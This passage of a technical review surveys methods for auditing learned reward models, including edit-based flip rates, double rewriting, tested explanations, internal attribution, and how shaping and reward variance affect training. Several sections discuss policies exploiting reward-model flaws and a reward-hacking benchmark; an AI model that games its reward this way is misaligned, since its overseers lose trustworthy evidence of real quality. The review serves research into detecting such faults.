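The method found reversals both by worsening the chosen response and by improving the rejected one in 69% of harmlessness comparisons and 80% of helpfulness comparisons. Two simpler editing methods did so in at most 26%. On HelpSteer2, whose responses are much longer, the first method's rate was only 33%.

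A comparison of three small reward models also provided a check on the method. Only one had been trained on the harmlessness data. On that data, its choices were especially sensitive to edits that made the chosen response more harmful, and it ranked attributes differently from the other two.

The model's behaviour on individual examples was stranger. For a question about betting on dog fights, it correctly scored a response that avoided answering above the rejected response. But adding disrespectful language or false information to the better response raised its score, as did adding tips for spotting a winning dog to the rejected one. Jiang and colleagues found that two reward models with 8 billion parameters similarly gave higher scores to disrespectful edits.

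In another example, two reward models preferred a response that protected someone's private phone number. The first reversed its choice when edits made the response less assertive or less appropriate in tone. The second reversed its choice only after edits to sensitivity and informativeness. Comparing the original choices would not have revealed this difference.

Flip rates depend on both the effect of an edit and how close the original scores were. An edit that lowers the higher score by 0.5 points reverses a choice between scores of 3 and 2.8, but not between 3 and 1. An auditor should therefore also record the change in score. An advantage of flip rates is that they stay the same under a prompt shift or any strictly increasing function applied to the scores.

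### Why RATE rewrites twice

Flip rates describe individual choices, but an auditor may want to know an attribute's average effect on the score. Comparing the average scores of responses with and without the attribute doesn't isolate that effect. If the negative film reviews in a dataset contain more typos, the difference in average scores between negative and other reviews will include the effect of the typos.

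A language model can rewrite each response to change the attribute, but it makes other changes too. GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, even when instructed to change nothing else. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) handles this by rewriting the response a second time to restore the original attribute, then comparing the two rewrites.

Suppose the reward is $a(w) + e(\xi)$, where $w$ is 1 if the response has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and $\xi$ stands for everything else that rewriting may alter. For a response that starts with the attribute, comparing the original with one rewrite gives

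$$a(1) - a(0) + \big[e(\xi) - e(\xi')\big].$$

The bracket is the bias, because $\xi$ comes from the original text and $\xi'$ from the rewriter. Comparing the second rewrite with the first gives

$$a(1) - a(0) + \big[e(\xi'') - e(\xi')\big].$$

Now both terms in the bracket come from the rewriter. If the rewriter's side effects are the same on average in both directions, the bracket averages to zero.

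Reber and colleagues tested this with an attribute that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. Rewriting it to start with a consonant also fixed the typos and raised the score to −5.6. Rewriting it again to start with a vowel left the score unchanged. A single rewrite would suggest that the vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while the double rewrite gives the correct answer of zero. Over the whole dataset, the bias of the simple average and the single rewrite grew as the team added more typos, but RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

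The cancellation depends on two assumptions. The first is that the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Suppose politeness is worth 1 point, but the rewriter also adds a helpful sentence worth 0.5 whenever it makes a response more polite. RATE would then estimate that politeness is worth 1.5. The second assumption is that the effects add up, so that fixing typos is worth the same in polite and impolite responses. The vowel test satisfies both assumptions unusually well, since a response's first letter has little to do with its quality. Attributes like helpfulness are harder to change in isolation.

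On several leading reward models, RATE estimated much smaller effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than the simple averages did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be largely an artefact of the test data. One reward model designed to reduce an earlier model's biases also improved less on length than the simple averages indicated. The extra rewrite is affordable, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

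Prompt shifts don't affect RATE's estimates, because both rewrites answer the same prompt. But the estimates are in the reward model's units, so comparing models requires a common scale. Reber and colleagues warn that adding an attribute to responses that lack it can have a very different effect from removing it from responses that have it. An auditor worried about a policy learning to flatter should therefore measure the effect of adding flattery.

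### Testing an explanation in both directions

Both Jiang and colleagues and Reber and colleagues have to name the attributes in advance. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to propose explanations for why one response scored higher than another, such as "presents the answer in a cleaner, more organized format". The paper tests each explanation with two edits. Adding the described behaviour to the lower-scoring response should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower its score.

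The explainer first learns to imitate explanations written by GPT-4o. It then proposes several explanations for each of thousands of response pairs, and a program tests them. Further training with DPO makes the explainer more likely to write explanations like those that passed and less likely to write ones like those that failed.

The table gives the success rates for one target reward model, FsfairX, on 300 new pairs with three explanations each. The contrastive explanations use three attributes that GPT-4o picked from a predefined list.

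| Source of the explanations | Adding raises the score | Removing lowers the score | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanations | 27% | 28% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 44% | 36% |
| Explainer before learning from the tests | 45% | 42% | 32% |
| Explainer after learning from the tests | 65% | 59% | 48% |

The feedback helps, but more than half of the best explainer's proposals still fail. On the other two target models, the best success rates were 41% and 45%. So a fluent explanation of a reward model's choice is more likely to fail this test than pass it, even when it comes from a language model trained for the task.

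The test also counts any change in the right direction, however small, which makes it easier to pass. If irrelevant edits moved scores up or down at random, a quarter of irrelevant explanations would pass. A better test would require a larger change than an unrelated edit of similar length produces.

The rates for contrastive explanations may be low because some attributes point the wrong way, or because proposals count as failures when no suitable edit exists. The test requires the behaviour to be clearly stronger in one response, which broad attributes like clarity may not satisfy. A general tendency for edits to raise scores would not fully explain the low rates. If edits moved the score regardless of the attribute, this tendency would increase the first rate and reduce the second, and the two would add up to about 100%, but they add up to 56%.

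Requiring both edits to succeed protects against some of the bias that RATE removes. If the rewriting model always fixes typos, adding or removing any behaviour will seem to raise the score, so the explanation fails. However, a correct explanation can fail for the same reason.

Neither edit is perfect, though. For the question "Why can cattle fly?", one explanation was that the reward model gives higher scores to responses that put a direct answer before any context. The lower-scoring response was muddled and at one point said that cattle have wings. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raised its score by 2.7, but also gave it a clear, correct answer. Moving the direct answer to the end of the higher-scoring response lowered its score by 1.3 and changed little except the order, so 1.3 is the better estimate of the effect of order.

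An explanation of a reward model's scores can pass a test and also reveal a fault in the model. Two responses to the problem $2v - 24 + 26 = 0$ were both wrong, since the answer is $v = -1$. One gave $v = 24$ with detailed steps and scored twice as high as the other, which gave only $v = 4$. Adding steps to the short response raised its score, and removing them from the long one lowered it. This reward model evidently gives credit for steps even when they lead to a wrong answer.

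He and colleagues used the explainer to find superficial behaviours like padding and polished wording, restricting the search to pairs where the reward model disagreed with people. They then added these behaviours to responses that people had rejected and trained the reward model to keep scoring those responses below the preferred ones. On a benchmark of reward hacking, the accuracy of one target model, RM-Mistral, rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on an equal amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the explanations. The explainer-based training beat ordinary data by 3.1 points for FsfairX and 0.4 for the third model.

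### Following the score through the network

Someone with access to a reward model's weights can ask which internal parts produce the score. Each layer of the network has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Every part adds a list of numbers to a running total $h$. At the final token, the reward head turns this total into a score:

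$$r = w_r^\top h_{\text{final}} + b_r.$$

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library built around the head's weights, $w_r$. Because $h_{\text{final}}$ is a sum of the parts' outputs, multiplying each output by $w_r$ splits the score into one contribution per part, which is called attribution. The library also supports a direct intervention, activation patching, which replaces one part's output with its output for the other response and measures the change in score.

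Nadaf applied the library to two 8-billion-parameter reward models, one from Skywork and the multi-objective ArmoRM. In Skywork's model, the reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the layers. In ArmoRM, it did so at 64% to 78% on average. Attribution gave most credit to the last layers, and the final feed-forward component ranked in the top ten in at least 192 of every 200 pairs.

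The interventions gave very different results from attribution. Nadaf ranked the 64 parts by the size of their attribution and again by the effect of replacing them. The average correlation between the two rankings was −0.26 for Skywork's model and −0.03 for ArmoRM. On one helpfulness pair, the final feed-forward part had the largest attribution, 5.6, but replacing it had almost no effect. Replacing the first feed-forward part changed the score by 30.

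This disagreement may arise partly because an early part of the model can write something that the reward head doesn't use but every later layer depends on. That part gets almost no credit, yet replacing it disrupts everything after it. The change of 30 is nearly five times the average gap between helpful and unhelpful responses, so the replacement may have broken the calculation instead of transferring a preference.

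The result for the final part is harder to explain. Nadaf argues that other parts compensate for a missing late part, but only a normalisation step and the reward head come after the final feed-forward part. Perhaps the final part contributed about the same amount to both responses, so swapping its outputs made no difference. Or the swap may not have lined up the final tokens of two responses of different lengths. Both possibilities need checking, especially since the correlations come from just three response pairs per model.

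Nadaf also looked for six directions in the network's internal activity that correspond to concepts, then added each to that activity and measured the score. In Skywork's model, the "agreement" direction raised the score most. But "confidence" and "hedging", which should be nearly opposite, raised it by similar amounts. The six directions may share something more general, such as the difference between a good and a bad response. In a separate probe, the same model strongly penalised sycophancy, but that probe used only two pairs. These results are too weak to justify editing the reward head.

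### Splitting the reward among experts

Attribution is more reliable if the reward model's parts run in parallel. A *mixture-of-experts* reward model has several small scorers, called experts. Each expert $k$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ a score $r_k(x,y)$, and a router gives that expert a weight $\pi_k(x)$ that depends on the prompt. The reward is the weighted sum $\sum_k \pi_k(x)\, r_k(x,y)$.

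Earlier work described an expert by the prompts on which it had the highest weight. This shows where the expert is used but not what it rewards. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, instead pick the response pairs with the largest *contribution contrast*,

$$c_k = \big|\pi_k(x)\,[r_k(x,y_w) - r_k(x,y_l)]\big|.$$

An expert with a weight of 0.9 that scores the two responses 0.1 apart has a contrast of 0.09. An expert with a weight of 0.4 that scores them 1 apart has a contrast of 0.4, so it affects the choice more despite its lower weight. A language model then describes what the ten pairs with the largest contrasts have in common.

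Wang and colleagues trained models with 20 experts on two datasets. On the pairs where an expert's contrast was largest, its choice matched the full model's 97% of the time on one dataset and 93% on the other. But removing the expert reversed the model's choice on only 1.3% of those pairs in the first dataset and 7.2% in the second.

Agreement measures whether an expert's contribution supports the model's final choice, while removal tests whether the choice depends on that expert. If the other weights stay the same, removing an expert changes the gap between two scores by exactly its signed contribution, so attribution and intervention agree by construction. The choice reverses only if the expert's contribution is larger than the model's margin. Most experts evidently supported the final choice without deciding it. When the team trained the experts without encouraging specialisation, agreement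 rose to 99.8%, but removing one almost never changed the choice because the experts were nearly identical.

On the same model, choosing examples by router weight gave a removal rate of 8.3%, slightly above the 7.9% for contribution contrast. The new method was clearly better on agreement, at 93% against 78%. But it can produce duplicate descriptions. On one dataset, three of the 20 experts got the description "Exact adherence to output-format constraints."

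### From findings to decisions

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| An edit changes individual rewards but not the difference between routes with the same ends | Treat the change as possible shaping and test more routes before retraining. |
| A hand-made input confirms that the reward uses a shortcut, such as a score display | Remove the shortcut from the training inputs and retrain. |
| One edit produces an alarming change, such as a higher score for an insult | Measure the average effect over many prompts, rewriting twice. |
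| Simple averages show a large bias but double rewriting doesn't | Fix the test data before changing the reward model. |
| An explanation passes in both directions and describes a superficial behaviour | Add training pairs in which the worse response has that behaviour, and compare the result with adding ordinary pairs. |
| An explanation passes in one direction only | Read the edited responses before acting on it. |
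| Attribution highlights an internal part but replacing it has no effect | Leave that part alone and check the intervention. |
| No test finds a fault | Examine the highest-scoring responses and train a policy in a controlled setting. |

The last row is there because finding no problems is weak evidence of safety. Michaud and colleagues warn that their methods can find problems but aren't guaranteed to, and could give engineers a false sense of security.

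### Whether the tools help people

Wang and colleagues asked five annotators to rate the example pairs and descriptions for five experts per method. The annotators rated contribution contrast highest for the coherence of the examples and the quality of the descriptions. These ratings show that the annotators found the descriptions clear and fitting, but not that they could use the descriptions to predict a score or find a fault.

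He et al. gave a language-model judge only an explanation and two responses. For FsfairX, the judge picked the higher-scoring response 92% of the time with the best explainer's explanations, compared with 75% with GPT-4o's. But the explainer had already been given information about which response scored higher. The test therefore measures how well an explanation distinguishes that pair, and an explanation that describes the winner's bullet points could pass even if bullet points don't affect the reward model's score.

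None of the six studies of saliency, edits and internal parts reports that people judged an unfamiliar reward model more accurately with the tool than without it. Sanneman and Shah's tests come closer, but they used linear rewards, which are much easier to explain than a language reward model.

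## Why equivalent rewards can train different policies

The equivalence theorems compare policies by their returns but don't determine which policy a training run will find. Jenner and Gleave list this as a limitation of their method. Potential shaping preserves the optimal policy but can make it easier or harder to find, so a policy trained on the simplified reward "might well differ" from one trained on the original. They expect the difference to matter most in environments where training is already difficult.

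### Shaping changes where learning starts

Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from each action in each state. After a move from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it changes the estimate by a fraction of the error

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a).$$

The estimates have to start somewhere, often at zero. As Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011), a note that first appeared in 2003, shaping has the same effect as adding the potential to the starting estimates. Suppose one learner gets the shaped reward and starts from $Q$, while another gets the unshaped reward and starts from $Q + \Phi$. The second learner's error is

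$$r + \gamma \max_{a'}\big[Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')\big] - \big[Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)\big].$$

This equals the first learner's error, except that the term $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ comes from the estimates instead of the reward. Given the same experience, the two learners make the same updates, and their estimates in state $s$ always differ by $\Phi(s)$. This difference is the same for every action, so it doesn't change the action probabilities of a learner that always takes the action with the highest estimate (a *greedy* learner), one that also takes occasional random actions, or one that follows a Boltzmann policy.

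The A-B-G chain shows how much the starting point matters. Suppose a greedy learner breaks ties at random, completely replaces each old estimate, and by chance waits at A first.

| Reward | Starting estimate for every action | Estimate for waiting at A after one wait | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reward | 0 | 0 | Random |
| Shaped by the optimal values | 0 | −0.09 | Move to B |
| Shaped with a potential of −1 at A and B | 0 | 0.1 | Wait again |
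| Shaped by the optimal values | −1 | −0.99 | Wait again |

These rewards all rank policies the same way. The one in the third row gives 0.1 for each move before the goal and 2 for reaching it. With this reward, the estimate for waiting climbs towards 1 while the estimate for moving to B stays at 0, so the greedy learner waits forever. If it occasionally took random actions, it would eventually stop waiting.

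The third row is the same as starting the estimates at −1 under the goal reward, well below the true values of 0.9 and 1. Wiewiora notes that when estimates start too low, the time to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Starting them too high keeps the growth polynomial in deterministic environments.

The last row shows that even the ideal potential can fail. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines this problem in a 25×25 grid with rewards shaped by the optimal values. It concludes that the agent's ability to recognise good actions from the shaped rewards depends entirely on its starting estimates. Estimates slightly below zero work best, because trying an optimal action then immediately raises its estimate, while trying other actions lowers theirs.

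If the search added shaping with potential $\Phi$, an engineer who uses a table of estimates can undo the effect of simplification by subtracting $\Phi$ from the starting estimates. Training on the simplified reward then proceeds exactly as training on the original would.

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this equivalence unrealistically strict, because the equivalence assumes that both learners see the same samples. This objection is weak when the learners store their estimates in a table, because both then have the same probability of taking each action at every step, and so of producing any given run. The objection is stronger for neural networks, where changing the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others, and the network may be unable to represent the potential. The safest course is to train on the original reward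 and use the simplified one for interpretation.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

A reward learned from people may already be heavily shaped. The usual model assumes that people compare clips by total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, consider what happens if people instead compare how far the decisions in each clip fall short of the best ones. In their example, two clips each have two steps with a reward of −1 per step, so both total −2, but one heads towards the goal and the other away from it. Most people would prefer the first, but the usual model predicts an even split.

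The alternative replaces reward in the Bradley-Terry formula with the optimal advantage, $A^*(s,a)$:

$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\text{clip 1}} A^*(s,a) - \sum_{\text{clip 2}} A^*(s,a)\Big).$$

In the A-B-G chain, moving from A to B and waiting at A both have a reward of 0, but their advantages are 0 and −0.09. If the goal reward is 20 instead of 1, the formula predicts that people prefer moving 86% of the time. A reward model fitted to such choices learns the advantages, which are the goal reward shaped by the optimal values.

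Using the exact advantages as the reward preserves the optimal policy at any discount factor, unlike other shaping. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and all others are negative, so the best possible return from any state is 0, and choosing the action with the highest immediate reward is optimal.

Learned advantages are only approximate, and equal-length clips again do not determine the constant added to each advantage. If the constant is 0.1, waiting at A earns a reward of 0.01 per step. Without discounting, waiting forever earns unlimited reward, so the agent never goes to G.

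Knox and colleagues traced failures to loops like this one, which start and end in the same state. If some loop has a positive total reward, an undiscounted agent will never finish the task. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will always finish, even when it should continue. The team learned advantages in 90 small gridworlds and compared using them as a reward for further training with using them directly, by taking the action with the highest learned advantage. The results differed in 75 of 1,080 runs. The sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which method would do better in 73 of those runs, and both methods were nearly optimal in the other two.

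A partial remedy is to let clips continue after the task ends, with the agent staying in the final state and receiving a reward of 0. In 30 random gridworlds, this moved the highest learned advantage in each state closer to zero. The team advises against shifting the highest value to zero by hand, because that could change the best policy if people do judge clips by total reward.

The accidental shaping can speed up training. In 100 gridworlds, Q-learning needed less experience with advantages learned from 100,000 comparisons than with the true reward. Its value estimates started at zero, which is the correct value of every state when the exact advantages are used as the reward. A program generated all these comparisons from the advantage formula, so the experiments show what happens if people choose this way but don't test whether they do.

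Simplifying a reward can therefore make it easier to read but worse for training. Removing the shaping from a learned advantage may reveal the goal, but an agent trained on the simplified reward has to reach the goal before it learns anything.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

For language models, a prompt shift leaves the gaps between the scores of different responses unchanged, but a surrogate can keep the responses in the same order and still change the gaps. Policy gradient methods such as GRPO learn from those gaps, so if all the likely responses have nearly the same score, the training signal is weak even when their order is correct.

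Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with *reward variance*, the variance of a reward model's scores over the responses a policy gives to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}.$$

For example, three equally likely responses with scores of 2, 1 and 0 have a variance of 0.67. Scores of 1.1, 1 and 0.9 give the same ranking but a hundredth of the variance, which makes the minimum time 4.6 times longer. The result holds for any reward used to measure progress, including the true one.

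In the main experiment, ArmoRM stood in for human judgement, so the team knew the "true" reward. They trained five reward models on comparisons labelled by ArmoRM, varying how many prompts had responses from the policy to be trained and how many had responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. A sixth model kept ArmoRM's ranking but compressed its scores. The team put all the rewards on a common scale and used each in three training runs of Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. The table shows a selection of the results.

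| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

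The perfectly accurate model with squeezed scores raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned models worked better than training on ArmoRM directly. After one epoch, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, one of which the team built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation for accuracy is not a general rule.

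High variance is not enough either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the least accurate had the highest variance for every policy. Training with that model raised its own score the most, but the true reward did not rise to match. The best reward model also depended on the starting policy. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models than under ArmoRM, and could fall.

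The effect also depends on the algorithm. If all of a prompt's scores shrank by the same factor, GRPO's normalisation would cancel the change. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) uses the same result about variance to decide how to allocate samples across prompts, because most prompts are too easy or too hard to produce any variance.

### Errors that help training

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that differences from the true reward can even speed up learning. Suppose a policy gives an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 49% and a bad one 50%, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. In the simplest version of the paper's model, the upward push on each answer is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average of 0.255. The push is about 0.007 for the excellent answer and 0.12 for the mediocre one, so training mostly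 reinforces the mediocre answer. The paper proves that this can stall progress for an arbitrarily long time. If the reward wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, training pushes up only the excellent answer.

The proofs assume a simple kind of policy, a single prompt and exact gradients. In experiments with real language models, accuracy measures that account for the harm of each error usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, though their predictions were sometimes still weak.

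A surrogate that drops partial credit might therefore train a better policy than the reward model it approximates, so good performance after training is not evidence that the surrogate is faithful.

### Same data and loss, different reward

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two reward models trained on the same comparisons with the same loss are interchangeable. It compares two common designs built from the same language models. An *explicit* reward model computes a score from the network's internal representation of the whole response. An *implicit* one uses DPO's formula, $\beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$, which can express the same preferences.

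In a controlled test, researchers used prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four responses that agreed and four that disagreed, and trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer the ones that agreed. Both types ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models still had 100% accuracy, while the implicit models had about 2%. Guessing would give 50%, so the implicit models had almost completely reversed the preference on the paraphrases.

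This happens because the scores of explicit and implicit reward models change differently during training. Raising an explicit model's score for one response also raises its scores for responses with similar internal representations, which tend to have similar meanings. An implicit model's score is a probability, which is shared among the words that could fill the same position, so making "yes" more likely can make "sure" less likely, even though both express agreement.

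The team then trained both designs on larger datasets, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and three runs each. The table shows their average accuracy.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
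| Mathematics | Same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Different mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Neither design always generalises better. The implicit models did better when trained on chat and tested on mathematics and code. The mathematics results show most clearly why it is risky to check a surrogate only on familiar data. The two designs were equally accurate on that data, but on a different mathematics dataset one was nearly perfect and the other was close to guessing.

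The explicit models also put larger gaps between responses, relative to the spread of their scores, which should help policy gradient training. On a graph puzzle, implicit models recognised correct solutions 99.3% of the time but could not produce any. This ruled out one popular explanation for the implicit models' weakness, that they must learn to write good answers in order to recognise them.

### Training changes the inputs

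Agreement between two reward models is measured only on particular inputs, and training moves the policy towards others. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a learned reward still works after this move. An agent usually trains alongside its reward model and produces the clips that people compare. The team froze the finished reward model, trained a new agent on it from scratch, and scored both agents with the true reward.

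In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, researchers varied how long the original agent practised between rounds of comparisons, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. More practice made the original agent better but new agents worse. With 8 million steps, most of the clips showed good running, and the researchers suspect that the reward model learned too little about how to get from bad running to good.

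Another cause appeared in a gridworld with two rooms, where the true reward was for staying in the inside room. The original agent rarely went outside, so the reward model had little data about it. Reward models made of a single network sometimes gave some outside squares higher rewards than any inside square, and some new agents went there and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five networks reduced these errors, and every new agent then did at least as well as the original. These tasks are simple, and the team doesn't claim the same fixes will work at a larger scale.

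The length of training matters too. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trained new policies on corrected rewards in three simulated tasks and got nearly optimal results, but performance in the glucose-monitoring task deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during the repair.

Errors on very unlikely responses matter less, at least early in training. Shang and colleagues prove that these errors hardly affect a policy within a limited training time, but the guarantee weakens exponentially as training continues. With features of length 1 and errors of at most 1, the bound guarantees that the two trained policies stay within 0.01 of each other for one unit of time only if the affected responses start with a total probability below about one in a million. For two units, the total must be below about one in 24 billion. The policies may stay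 much closer in real training than this worst-case bound implies, but a feature found in 1% of responses is far too common for the guarantee to cover.

### Choosing test inputs

The original reward model's training data are a sensible first test set, since the original is most reliable on them. The second set should be responses from the policy about to be trained, on the prompts it will train on. In the Pythia experiment, the reward model trained only on UltraFeedback responses was the most accurate of the five learned models on those responses and the least accurate on the policy's own. Testing on paraphrases and translations shows whether the original and simplified models' agreement depends on wording. For control tasks, the inputs should include clumsy behaviour and recoveries from it, because a new agent is clumsy at first.

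The most informative samples come from policies trained against the rewards, so the engineer should train one policy on the original reward and another on the simplified version. The first will find behaviour that the simplified reward scores too low, and the second will find behaviour that it scores too high.

The earlier surrogate that omits a rare feature shows why it isn't enough to compare reward models on samples from one policy. The omission is almost undetectable in samples from a policy trained on the surrogate, because the feature stays rare. In samples from the policy trained on the original reward model, 60% of responses have the feature. Exactly one response has it in 48% of pairs, and the surrogate chooses wrongly in half of those, so agreement drops from 99% to 76%.

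It helps to repeat the training run from different random starts and to save samples throughout each run, since a fault may appear only late. If the engineer uses these samples to correct the surrogate, the next test needs a newly trained policy, which may expose a different gap. These tests use the computation that reading a reward was meant to save, so it makes sense to run them only on the final candidate.

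Scoring both policies with both rewards helps to find out why the two trained policies differ. Rewards that rank all policies alike will put these two in the same order, apart from sampling error. If both rewards give the policy trained on the original a higher score, training on the simplified version fell short. If each reward gives a higher score to the policy trained on it, the rewards do not rank all policies alike. If training used a drift penalty, the scores should include it.

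### What to report with a simplified reward

To interpret a simplified reward, a reader needs to know the equivalence class, the inputs, the training method and the remaining error. The description of the training method should include the algorithm, its starting point, the length of training and any drift penalty. The table gives these facts for the A-B-G chain and for the surrogate that omits a rare feature.

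| | Chain reward shaped by the optimal values | Surrogate without the rare feature |
|---|---|---|
| Class | Potential shaping at $\gamma = 0.9$, which preserves the ranking of all policies | None, because the surrogate is an approximation |
| Inputs | All five possible transitions | Random pairs from the starting policy and from a policy trained on the original |
| Training method | Greedy Q-learning with every estimate starting at 0 | KL-regularised training at its optimum, with $\beta = 1$ |
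| Remaining error | None in the ranking, but learning speed differs from the goal reward's | Disagreement on 1% of pairs before training and 24% after; the feature's final share is 1% instead of 60% |
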